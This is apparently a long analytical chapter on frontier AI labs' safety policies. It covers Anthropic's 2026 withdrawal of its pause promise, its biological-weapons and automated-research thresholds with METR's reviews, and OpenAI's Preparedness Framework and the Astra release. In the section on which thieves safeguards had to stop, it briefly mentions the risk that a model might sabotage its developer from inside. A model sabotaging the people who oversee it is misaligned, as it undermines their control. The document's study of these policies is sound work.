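Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests had produced ambiguous results, so it could not use them to persuade governments and other labs that a threshold had been crossed. Second, governments had moved slowly on AI safety and were giving priority to growth and competition. Third, a single company might be unable to build the safeguards that the higher levels would require. Anthropic cites the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which says that meeting its strictest standard for protecting a model against theft is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 so that it was easy to meet, but thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

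Anthropic also argues that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe. Labs with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its influence and its ability to study the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen when it made the change.

Holden Karnofsky has made a fuller case for the rewrite. He helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the RSP, and began pushing for the rewrite a month later. Critics have pointed out that he has a large financial interest in the company through his marriage to Daniela Amodei, its president.

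Karnofsky objects to rigid promises made before anyone knows what will be needed. The people who wrote these policies in 2023 had to guess which safeguards would matter years later. If they guessed wrong, the promise could force a company to do something that makes nobody safer. It could also require something that helps a little but places an enormous burden on the company, which would turn staff and other companies against safety rules in general. He wants the most risk reduction for each unit of harm to the business. He says this is because he expects it to produce more safety, not because he values business goals for their own sake.

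Karnofsky's main example is ASL-4. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that their models would reach its thresholds within two years. Staff generally understood the policy to require protection against theft by state-backed groups at that point. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this in time without a pause that might last years, or restrictions with much the same effect. He did not think such a slowdown would be a good idea for Anthropic, so he considered it a mistake to have a policy that appeared to require one.

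Karnofsky also thinks the rule distorted the company's judgement. If finding that a model is dangerous means stopping, the people assessing it are under constant pressure to argue that it is below the threshold or that its safeguards are sufficient. Ainslie and Monterosso's work on personal rules predicts this, and it is probably his strongest point. But it does not show that Anthropic had to withdraw the promise, because the company could have given the assessment to outsiders who lose nothing when a model fails, although good outside assessors were scarce and the evidence would still have been ambiguous.

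Karnofsky doubts that a pause by Anthropic alone would alert the public. In the political climate of early 2026, he expected it to make the company look deluded and to make it easier for rivals to raise money and hire. He also thinks a leading company is better placed to propose that everyone stop racing than one that has already dropped out. He accepts that pausing alone might be right in some future circumstances, but that would depend on the political situation and on who would find the evidence convincing. He does not believe he could reliably write those conditions down in advance.

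### What the old rule achieved

Karnofsky favours targets that are ambitious, achievable and likely to be useful however events turn out, rather than rigid promises. His best evidence comes from Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks. ASL-3 required the company to make it hard to get help with chemical and biological weapons from its models. Researchers prioritised classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests and answers, largely because of pressure from the policy.

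Besides building the classifiers, Anthropic needed engineers to fit them into its products and keep them fast and cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure that companies reselling the models used the same protection. These people worked in different departments and had other priorities, but the RSP gave them a common goal and made one officer responsible for coordinating them. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have reached the same level of protection without the RSP or something very much like it.

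This is an insider's testimony, and there is no comparable company without an RSP to check it against. Karnofsky is unsure whether the protection was worth the effort. But he describes specific work that a company under commercial pressure would be tempted to neglect, and his account of why the rule helped is believable.

He reports mixed results for security. ASL-3 led Anthropic to concentrate on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave its systems, and he is not sure that these deserved so much attention. Staff also disagreed about whether the standard was an undemanding one that Anthropic could meet or a demanding one that it could not.

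Experiments on deadlines lend him some support. A safety team facing an impossible standard might stop trying, as Bisin and Hyndman's students did after giving up on their first list.

The jailbreak defences give less support to Karnofsky's case against firm promises. The requirement behind them was achievable, as he says, but it was also a condition of releasing the model. Anthropic says it wanted the policy to make staff treat safeguards as requirements for training and launching models. The rule therefore succeeded by combining an achievable target with the threat of a delay, and the Roadmap keeps only the target. Karnofsky calls it an open question whether the Roadmap will be as powerful, though he is fairly optimistic.

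### The case that Anthropic broke its word

Many critics accept that circumstances had changed. Their complaint is that Anthropic had let people believe its promise would survive such changes.

One of them says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company to the mast. He had asked about a looser assurance that Anthropic would not advance the abilities of AI models, which he thought it had broken. Employees replied that the company had never clearly promised that, but that the RSP was an explicit commitment and he should hold Anthropic to it. If his account is right, they used the policy as evidence that the company could be trusted.

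Critics also say that people relied on the promise, and that some chose jobs because of it. One would expect this harm when a lab cancels its own penalty. Karnofsky thinks there is probably some truth in this criticism, but says he has seen few specific accounts of who promised what, or of who made an important decision because of a promise.

Critics mainly object that if Anthropic's leaders could change the commitment whenever they no longer wanted to pause, then whether the company paused depended mostly on their willingness to do so. Outsiders could not judge that willingness from the thresholds in the document. One critic suggests that Anthropic should have described the RSP from the start as an internal document, published for information, which it was free to change. A defender who had once insisted that the policy's text made clear when the company would pause now replies that he was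 describing what the text required at the time, not claiming that it would never change.

Karnofsky answers that it is wrong to say Anthropic can revise the policy at any time, because the rewrite took about a year of hard work. That effort did slow the change, but only people inside the company or its governing bodies had to be persuaded, and the public had no say.

Critics also argue that a company is careful because of what it does, so one that keeps pace with reckless competitors is no longer the careful company whose influence was worth protecting. Others say that Anthropic treated political support for a slowdown as outside its control, when it could have told the public that competition was forcing it to drop a safety promise and that governments should make a pause possible. Karnofsky agrees that companies cannot be left to manage the danger alone, but he says that the disappointment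 about regulation was already familiar by 2026 and that he was excited about the new policy.

The dispute continued into the autumn. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI listed the withdrawal of the promise among complaints about Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

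### Whether a pause was ever the aim

Karnofsky says that these policies were meant to push companies to work on safeguards, to test practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He says that bringing about a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal. The three aims he lists don't require an unbreakable promise.

His earlier writing mostly supports him. In an essay about pausing, he hoped the policies would unite people behind pausing under certain conditions, and that this consensus would lead to regulation. He did not predict that companies would pause on their own. In a later report on if-then commitments, he warned that responsible companies might keep their promises while others rushed ahead. He suggested an escape clause that would release a company if someone outside the agreement was close to building more capable models.

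But the same report describes the commitments as a promise to delay development "if needed" until the safeguards are ready, and that passage does not mention what other companies do. Readers could reasonably take this as a promise to pause even if other companies did not. Still, one of the sharpest critics of the change says that Karnofsky's own statements seem fine to him and that he objects to what other employees said.

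Karnofsky's record therefore clears him of most of the charge of changing his story, but it does not settle what Anthropic promised. The best evidence of the promise is the company's own description, in version 3.0, of an earlier commitment that applied regardless of what other developers did. Karnofsky also regrets that the original policy gave such a strong impression that Anthropic was promising to act alone. He was explaining what he had hoped the policies would do, while outsiders were relying on what Anthropic had written and what its staff had told them.

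### Erosion, open repeal or learning

The changes up to 2025 look partly like erosion. Anthropic relaxed its testing schedule, dropped the promise to define the next level's tests in advance and narrowed the list of thieves it had to stop, each time for a plausible reason. But it also added thresholds and oversight, and kept the central promise to pause, so the pattern is much weaker than at NASA. Version 3.0 openly repealed that promise in one step, and Anthropic explained why.

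Whether the withdrawal was also a case of learning depends on what Anthropic knew in 2023. Quinn advised the self-torturer to keep to a plan that had correctly anticipated the facts. By that reasoning, the ambiguity of the test results is a good reason to revise the policy, because Anthropic had expected much clearer ones. The failure of governments to act is a fair but weaker reason, since it was always possible. Anthropic says it had foreseen that the later standards would be difficult to meet alone. METR's original proposal had already discussed what to do if others rushed ahead, so competition was not news either. New evidence can explain why Anthropic rewrote its thresholds and safeguards, but it explains less well why the company gave up the promise to wait for them.

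The timing also fits a preference that reverses as the choice comes near. Anthropic made the promise when the hardest thresholds were far off and withdrew it when its leaders thought those thresholds might be two years away. But pressure from rivals would have produced the same timing, as would a growing understanding of how demanding the safeguards were. Nothing published so far distinguishes between these explanations. The competitor conditions offer a partial test. If every rival could show strong safeguards and Anthropic still refused to delay, competition would no longer explain the refusal.

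Research on lapses suggests another problem with the withdrawal. Like a smoker who decides that her rule never covered certain situations, Anthropic kept firm promises where it expected to succeed and exempted the situation where it expected to fail. This was more honest than breaking the rule in secret, and it may have protected the safeguards that already worked. But Anthropic changed the rule before it could break it, so there is no lapse on record. Outsiders have still learned that the company's promises last only as long as its board agrees with them, so they should give its new ones less weight.

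Two decisions in 2026 show that Anthropic can still hold back without a promise to pause. In *"I take responsibility"*, Constantin (2026) reports Amodei as saying that the company had its powerful Mythos-class models in February but kept them from general release until June, while it strengthened its safeguards against hacking. Only a small group of partners working on cyber defence had access in the meantime. None of the four thresholds in version 3.0 concerns hacking, so the RSP's promises do not explain the delay. In November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would also delay training its next model. These decisions give outsiders little basis for predicting when the company will hold back again.

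Anthropic could have taken the less drastic option of keeping the promise and using an escape clause if rivals forced it to continue scaling. METR's original proposal would have required a company using the clause to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe, and to take responsibility for continuing. Karnofsky says waiting to use the clause would not obviously have been wrong, but he thinks the old promise and the new Roadmap would have given safety teams conflicting priorities. He also thinks METR's language was based on an overestimate of how clearly tests would reveal the danger.

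Version 3.0 preserves some of that accountability. Anthropic must acknowledge when it believes its models pose significant risks, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. If it cites its rivals' behaviour to justify going ahead when industry-wide risk is high, it must also explain what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation. But it can make this admission in a periodic report, with redactions, instead of raising an alarm when it decides to continue.

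## Anthropic's thresholds for biological weapons and automated AI research

Anthropic's policy has always depended on someone being able to tell when a model has crossed a capability threshold. This has been especially hard to judge for two abilities, helping people make biological weapons and speeding up AI research. Anthropic activated stricter safeguards against biological weapons in May 2025 without knowing whether any of its models required them. In November 2026 it announced, based on a forecast, that it had met its threshold for automated AI research.

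### What a beginner could do with a model's help

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the lower biological threshold at models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

Testers can find out in an afternoon whether a model answers questions about viruses correctly, but it is much harder to learn whether a beginner with those answers could grow a virus. Testers cannot have volunteers build a real weapon to find out. The outcome also depends on how much the beginner could have done with a search engine, and on how often laboratory work fails for reasons no manual mentions.

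The 2023 policy tried to avoid this problem by choosing tests in advance and adding a safety margin. Testers were to use 1% of computing power to draw out a model's abilities, and to keep a sixfold buffer between current models and the threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped both figures. It said that the science of testing was too immature to show how large the buffer should be, and that preset tests could miss new dangers or raise false alarms.

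Anthropic now required itself to make "an affirmative case" that each model was "sufficiently far" from the threshold. This put the burden of proof on the company, as a cautious outsider would want. But with the buffer removed, the company also decided what counted as sufficiently far.

### Safeguards without a finding of danger

By May 2025 Anthropic could no longer show that its most capable models were below the threshold, so it activated its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. It did not conclude that any model had crossed the threshold.

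Anthropic later called this position a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the biology tests that staff can run quickly and easily, so it cannot argue convincingly that the risk is low, but those tests are too weak to show that the risk is high.

Anthropic supported a large wet-lab trial, a study of practical laboratory work, to get better evidence. It describes the results as ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. Its announcement gives no figures for the trial, so readers cannot tell how large an effect it could have detected. A study with few participants may be inconclusive even when the true effect is large.

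The delay matters more when a trial finds no benefit. If beginners did much better with an older model, newer and more capable models would presumably help them at least as much, but if they did no better, the result would be weak evidence about the newer models. Slow trials can therefore show that a lab has crossed a threshold, but hardly ever that its latest model is still below it. If a lab must prove safety and its trials take longer than its release cycle, it will end up putting safeguards on every new model.

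Anthropic has a higher threshold for new kinds of weapon, and it redefined that threshold in May 2026. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. The team would have to be able to design and spread a weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

"Otherwise" means, for example, in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. This fixed baseline prevents a rival's release from loosening the limit, as it could under Meta's promise about models that "uniquely enable" a threat. It also makes the threshold harder to test over time, because fewer scientists who work without newer AI will be available for comparison.

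### Which thieves the safeguards had to stop

Anthropic changed its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, shortly before activating it. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded from its scope only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees under a foreign government's control. The new wording excluded every employee under a government's control, as well as sophisticated insiders acting for themselves.

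For biological weapons, Anthropic argued that jailbreaks were more likely than theft to give large numbers of people a model without safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. For automated AI research, it worried mainly that a model might sabotage the company from inside, which doesn't require theft.

On a sympathetic reading, Anthropic had written a requirement broader than the danger justified and corrected it. Guarding against an unlikely thief takes effort away from guarding against jailbreaks, and the company published the change with its reasons.

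A sceptic would point to the timing, and would add that the argument about jailbreaks overlooks what could happen after a theft. An employee who stole a model could sell it or put it online, and then anyone with suitable computers could run it without safeguards. One theft could therefore create the crowd of unrestricted users that Anthropic feared, and the company could not recall a stolen copy the way it can fix a jailbreak. Theft is less likely because few employees could carry it out, but that doesn't reduce the harm it would cause.

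The changelog does not show whether staff first found the old requirement unnecessary or hard to meet. The change probably added little biological risk, since skilled thieves inside the company are rarer than users who try to get around safeguards with clever prompts, but Anthropic still lost some credibility. The company could have activated the standard as written, published an exception for insiders, and revised the text later. Outsiders would then have seen how far its security fell short of the original promise.

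### Redefining the threshold for AI research

Anthropic has changed its mind more often about AI research, as its changelog shows.

| Version | Definition or change |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Stricter safeguards apply automatically once a model can copy itself and adapt without human help |
| 2.0, October 2024 | That ability only prompts more testing and preparation; a new threshold covers models that can significantly advance AI development |
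| 2.1, March 2025 | Two levels: fully automating entry-level research, and dramatically speeding up the rate of scaling |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Models that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Some substantive changes to how Anthropic decides whether it has met the threshold |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Overall progress has to speed up; it is not enough that progress would be much slower without AI |

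Under the July version, Anthropic meets the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also meets the threshold if AI progress accelerates dramatically. For this, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate it would expect without much help from AI. The rate must also be twice the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and further acceleration must look likely if the trend continues.

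Doubling the speed of AI progress requires more than doubling the yearly gain, because gains multiply. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Two such years produce an 81-fold gain, which a lab at double speed has to achieve in one. If computing power still only triples, better algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress.

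The July change settled a disagreement about what the threshold should capture. Anthropic decided that AI doubling the speed of research, compared with research without AI, would not count if it only offset a slowdown, such as one caused by a growing scarcity of good ideas. It wanted to catch the start of a process in which AI improves AI at an increasing rate. That aim is reasonable, but it makes the threshold harder to meet. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

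### Evidence that the models fell short

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic judged that the danger from automated research was low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists evidence the company relied on: internal tests of research ability, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how its staff used the model. Most of this evidence was not public.

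In May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the survey was too small, its questions were too coarse, and their framing could have affected the answers. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

METR had its own reasons to distrust people's estimates of how much AI helps them. In an early 2025 trial, METR (2025) found that experienced software developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools were making them faster. AI models have improved greatly since then, so the 19% figure no longer applies, but the trial shows that people can misjudge whether AI is speeding them up or slowing them down.

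Tests of research ability have the same problem as the quick biology tests. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that METR estimates a model's ability by giving it a mix of tasks it can solve and harder ones it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR could not put a firm upper limit on its ability. Without that limit, the test cannot support an argument that the model is safely below a threshold.

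By August, the question was whether the speed-up from AI exceeded a factor of two. In the public version of its Risk Report that month, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up but put it below two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, contrasts this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought the estimate more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

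METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July, one week after the July definition took effect, posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by then. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not yet crossed it.

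### METR's estimate that progress had doubled

METR published that review on 5 November 2026 together with a larger study. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on models, computing power and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

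METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Its main published evidence is an index combining many test scores, which showed progress since October 2025 to be 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9.

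Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR says the estimates may differ because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because its models are less tuned to such tests than its rivals' models.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, although other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica also warns that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work.

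Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the faster trend becomes clear only when internal models are included. Someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump with the Mythos class and otherwise no change in the rate.

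No existing measurement of the speed of AI research is precise enough to make two a bright line, even though the threshold is numerical. METR's central estimate is 1.9, and its interval extends well to either side of two, so careful people can look at the same data and disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She bases this on the public assessment and the wording of the policy. She also estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. If computing power grows no faster than before, doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter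 equally, effective labour has to rise by the square of that speed-up, or about four to nine times. She thinks the figure may be nearer ten, because researchers use up the easier ideas. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelve.

Her rough figures suggest that a threshold on overall progress gives a late warning, because a company may already depend on AI for most of its research by the time progress has doubled. A threshold on how much faster each researcher works would give an earlier warning but would rely on the kind of staff estimates that METR distrusts. Counting output can overstate the speed-up in progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025, far more than the speed-up in its models' progress.

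### A threshold met by forecast

Anthropic made the declaration on 10 November in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of its paperwork for selling shares to the public. Zinner traces how the wording changed. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it admitted that this had already happened and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than what it had observed from current models.

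The day before, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the safety document published with the model, that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's future pace. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

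Anthropic has a good reason to consider forecasts when deciding whether a threshold has been met. Test scores show how fast research was moving when staff built the models, so a lab that waits for them to confirm an acceleration will react late. But forecasts are harder to check than scores. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and its redactions prevented METR from publishing the company's forecasts. Relying on forecasts also lets a company delay declaring a threshold met by predicting slower progress.

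Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop, because in February it had withdrawn its promise to pause. The company was left with the security research, record-keeping and testing it already planned, and a duty to obtain an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report on a "highly capable" model. Anthropic may divide the report's sections among several reviewers, and may withhold from them only what it must to comply with the law or preserve its legal rights.

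It is unclear whether that duty has begun. Anthropic calls a model highly capable if it concludes that the model crosses the threshold for automated AI research. But the threshold can also depend on how fast the company as a whole is progressing, and Anthropic met it on that basis without naming a model that had crossed it. The duties could be read as applying now or as applying once the expected models arrive. In the filing, Anthropic said only that it was "evaluating the implications".

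### Who has to prove what

Anthropic dealt with uncertainty differently in the two cases. In 2025, it acted on biological weapons because it could not rule out the danger. In August 2026, it privately thought that its AI research might well have passed a factor of two, but it treated the threshold as unmet. If it had applied the standard it used for biological weapons, a "plausible" case that it had passed the threshold would have been enough to treat it as met.

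A lab that must add safeguards unless it can rule out danger bears their expense even when it is unsure they are needed. If it wants to continue as before, it will look for reassurance, perhaps by running easy tests or defining the danger narrowly. But it also has a reason to fund better tests, because a clear negative result would spare it that expense.

A lab that has to act only after someone has shown danger benefits from uncertainty. It loses nothing if a trial is slow, small or never run, and it can respond to each worrying result by asking for stronger proof. Thiokol's managers switched from the cautious rule, which required proof of safety, to this one in a single evening, when they began trying to prove that the booster would fail.

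The cautious rule is not always right, because some safeguards cost much more than others. Suppose that a safeguard costs C and would prevent a harm of size H, and that p is the chance that the model is dangerous. Acting is worthwhile if

p > C / H

Suppose a dangerous model would do 100 units of harm, screening its answers costs 2 units, and a pause lasting years costs 40. The lab should then screen if the chance of danger is above 2%, and pause only if it is above 40%. If the evidence leaves the chance at 20%, the lab should screen but not pause. This reasoning is a fair defence of how Anthropic behaved. Anthropic says it could adopt the ASL-3 safeguards at a reasonable cost, but it did not think that of the protections its higher levels would have required.

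However, a company bears only part of the harm from a disaster. If it counts only a tenth of the 100 units, it will not screen answers until the chance of danger reaches 20%, and it will not pause even if danger is certain. So the formula supports different burdens of proof for different safeguards, but not letting the lab set them.

### Whether precaution saved the line

Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, without proof that any model had crossed the biological weapons threshold. If it had waited for its laboratory trial to prove danger, its models might still lack those safeguards. The drawback is that nobody can say which model crossed the threshold, or whether any has. The threshold therefore did little to persuade governments and other labs, which was one of its original purposes. This was a good trade for Anthropic's users and the public, because the safeguards were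 affordable and the harm could be enormous. But the precaution worked only because Anthropic had promised in advance to treat doubt as a reason to act.

The declaration about AI research is weaker evidence of caution because it committed Anthropic to little that the company had not already planned by then. Anthropic had narrowed the threshold's definition four months earlier, but it still acknowledged the acceleration and declared the threshold met before its current models had clearly met it. That early declaration fits Karnofsky's argument that a company judges its models more honestly when a finding of danger does not force it to stop. The drawback is that a threshold does not restrain a lab that can cross it without changing its plans.

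Anthropic suggests that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder requirements. A lab could then start recording and monitoring its AI systems' research at the first sign of acceleration, when the burden is small, and require outside review before the evidence is conclusive. It would still need to decide in advance how much doubt would justify a pause, a figure that Anthropic's policy no longer provides.

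## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the Astra model

Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause, but OpenAI's written policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, still includes one. A revision in April 2025 required OpenAI to halt development of any model at the highest level of danger until it had specified suitable safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI found that a new model called Astra might have reached that level for hacking. It paused some work on Astra, continued the rest under stricter controls, and released the model 27 days after announcing this possibility.

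### What the highest level required in 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four dangers: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models that act on their own. OpenAI rated each model from low to critical on all four, first without safeguards and then with them. It could release a model only if the rating with safeguards was medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if that rating was high or lower.

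A model with critical abilities could therefore reach the public if its safeguards lowered the rating by two levels. OpenAI promised to have safeguards ready by the time a model became critical, so the rule applied to both forecasts and finished models. OpenAI also required "dependable evidence" that such a model would not begin a task at the critical level of risk unless explicitly told to.

A model could count as critical for hacking in two ways. One was to write zero-day exploits without human help, for flaws of every severity and across all software projects. Zero-day exploits are attacks on flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. The other way was to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

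OpenAI illustrated the rule with an imaginary case that resembles Astra's. In it, staff find a better way of prompting models and forecast critical hacking ability within six months, when a new model will finish training. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, urgently reviews the forecast, and the chief executive accepts it. OpenAI then stops training the model until it has safeguards in place, and a qualified outside auditor, if OpenAI can find one, confirms that they are good enough.

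*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an early response, welcomed the framework but objected that its critical thresholds were too high and that the policy would work only if OpenAI honoured its spirit.

### What OpenAI changed in 2025

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion and the two lower ratings. It kept the High and Critical levels for three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research.

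| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First test for Critical hacking ability | Zero-day exploits across all software projects | Zero-day exploits in many hardened, critical systems |
| Developing a Critical model | Only if safeguards lower the risk to high | Halt until OpenAI specifies safeguards for this level, which must then "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Releasing a Critical model | Only if safeguards lower the risk to medium | Only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
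| Evidence that the model is aligned | Required | One of several acceptable arguments |
| A rival with weaker safeguards | No provision | OpenAI may lower its own requirements |

Some of these changes made the policy stricter. A model can attack many important systems well before it can attack all software, so the new hacking test gives an earlier warning. The instruction to halt is also blunter than anything in the first version.

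But OpenAI can end the halt by specifying the safeguards, which is easier than building them. It must then meet a separate requirement that the safeguards work well enough during development. The framework's appendix has pages of example safeguards for the High level and none for Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the watchdog AI Lab Watch, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical abilities. OpenAI acknowledged this, writing that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

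OpenAI had a good reason to change its release rule, but the new rule is vaguer. Under the first version, OpenAI repeated its danger tests on a model after adding safeguards, a method it later called flawed. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests will score low on danger in those tests, even if an attacker could get round the refusals. Staff now list the ways a model could cause severe harm, choose safeguards against each, and decide how to measure each safeguard and what result it must achieve. This is probably a better way to assess safety, but it replaced a rating of medium with the words "sufficiently minimize", a standard that honest people could interpret differently when judging the same model.

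OpenAI also loosened its commitments to outside checks and safety drills. In the 2023 text, it promised independent audits of test results and yearly drills. In the 2025 text, it offers outside testing if it thinks a release warrants it and a tester is available, and it gives the drills low priority.

The same people decide under both versions of the framework. The chief executive or their appointee makes the final decision and can do so without consulting the Safety Advisory Group, whose members the company's leaders choose. Unless the board reverses a decision, the framework is a personal rule, and the people who want to release a model can also judge whether the rule allows it.

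### A clause for careless rivals

The clause about rivals applies when another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical ability and may have weaker safeguards than OpenAI has promised. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements for that kind of danger, on four conditions:

1. It has rigorously confirmed what the other developer has done.
2. It judges that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.
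3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
4. It keeps its safeguards stronger than the other developer's and shares information to back this up.

The reasoning is that a safeguard protects people less once criminals can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. If a rival's model will write an attack for anyone who asks, a refusal from OpenAI's model inconveniences customers and stops few criminals.

METR's 2023 model clause would require a lab using it to declare its own scaling unsafe. Few chief executives would want to sign that statement, which is a good reason to require it. OpenAI's clause instead requires a statement that the overall risk has hardly changed, which is much easier to sign.

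Google DeepMind was less specific, writing in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Anthropic has since gone further than any of these clauses by dropping its general promise.

### Whether the clause limits exceptions or invites them

Bénabou and Tirole's model of willpower suggests that a flexible rule can survive if other people can tell whether an excuse is genuine. OpenAI's clause meets that standard fairly well, because a rival's release is usually public and OpenAI cannot use the clause in secret. The requirement to remain stricter than the rival also sets a minimum, although how low it is depends on the least careful developer.

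The excuse also has to be rare, but several companies now build models that can find security flaws, and some publish the weights, so users can remove the safeguards. The condition about rivals could soon be met almost all the time. The main remaining restraint would then be OpenAI's own judgement of whether it was adding a "meaningful" amount of risk.

That judgement can erode in the same way as the scaling decisions. Suppose ten labs adopted the clause, and each in turn relaxed its safeguards enough to raise the overall risk by 5%. Each could reasonably call its own contribution too small to matter, but together they would raise the overall risk by 63%. Each lab would have compared its increase with a total that already included the earlier increases, much as NASA judged new O-ring damage by the damage it had already accepted.

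Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions when OpenAI doesn't invoke the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group assesses whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other developers' models already pose. A careless release by another developer could therefore lead the group to judge OpenAI's existing safeguards sufficient. OpenAI would not have to announce anything, because it would not have changed its requirements.

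Even without the clause, OpenAI could lower its requirements by amending the framework, which requires a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group and approval from OpenAI's leaders. The clause is harder to use than an amendment because OpenAI has to satisfy all four conditions and explain itself publicly. It therefore limits exceptions only as long as the leaders choose to use it instead of amending the framework. A better clause would let someone outside the company confirm the facts about the rival, and would expire after a fixed time unless OpenAI made the case again.

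OpenAI did not rely on the clause in its announcements about Astra. It defended the release by pointing to its own safeguards, so the clause remains untested.

### From doubt to release

OpenAI first raised the possibility of a Critical model in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Tests over the previous few days had shown a large advance in hacking, and the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical ability. It had rated its earlier models High at most. The 2025 framework remained in force throughout the events that followed.

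| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What the 2025 framework required |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced its doubts and paused any work on Astra that did not meet new security controls | Extra safeguards for a model forecast to become Critical; a halt for a model that was Critical, until OpenAI specified safeguards |
| 18 August | Reported that some work on Astra was continuing under the new controls, and promised to revise the framework | No fixed date for a revision, though OpenAI had expected to make one before any model became Critical |
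| 28 August | Restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra | Sufficient safeguards during the development of a Critical model |
| 1 September | Declared Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release | A decision by OpenAI's leaders, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra | Sufficient safeguards before release |

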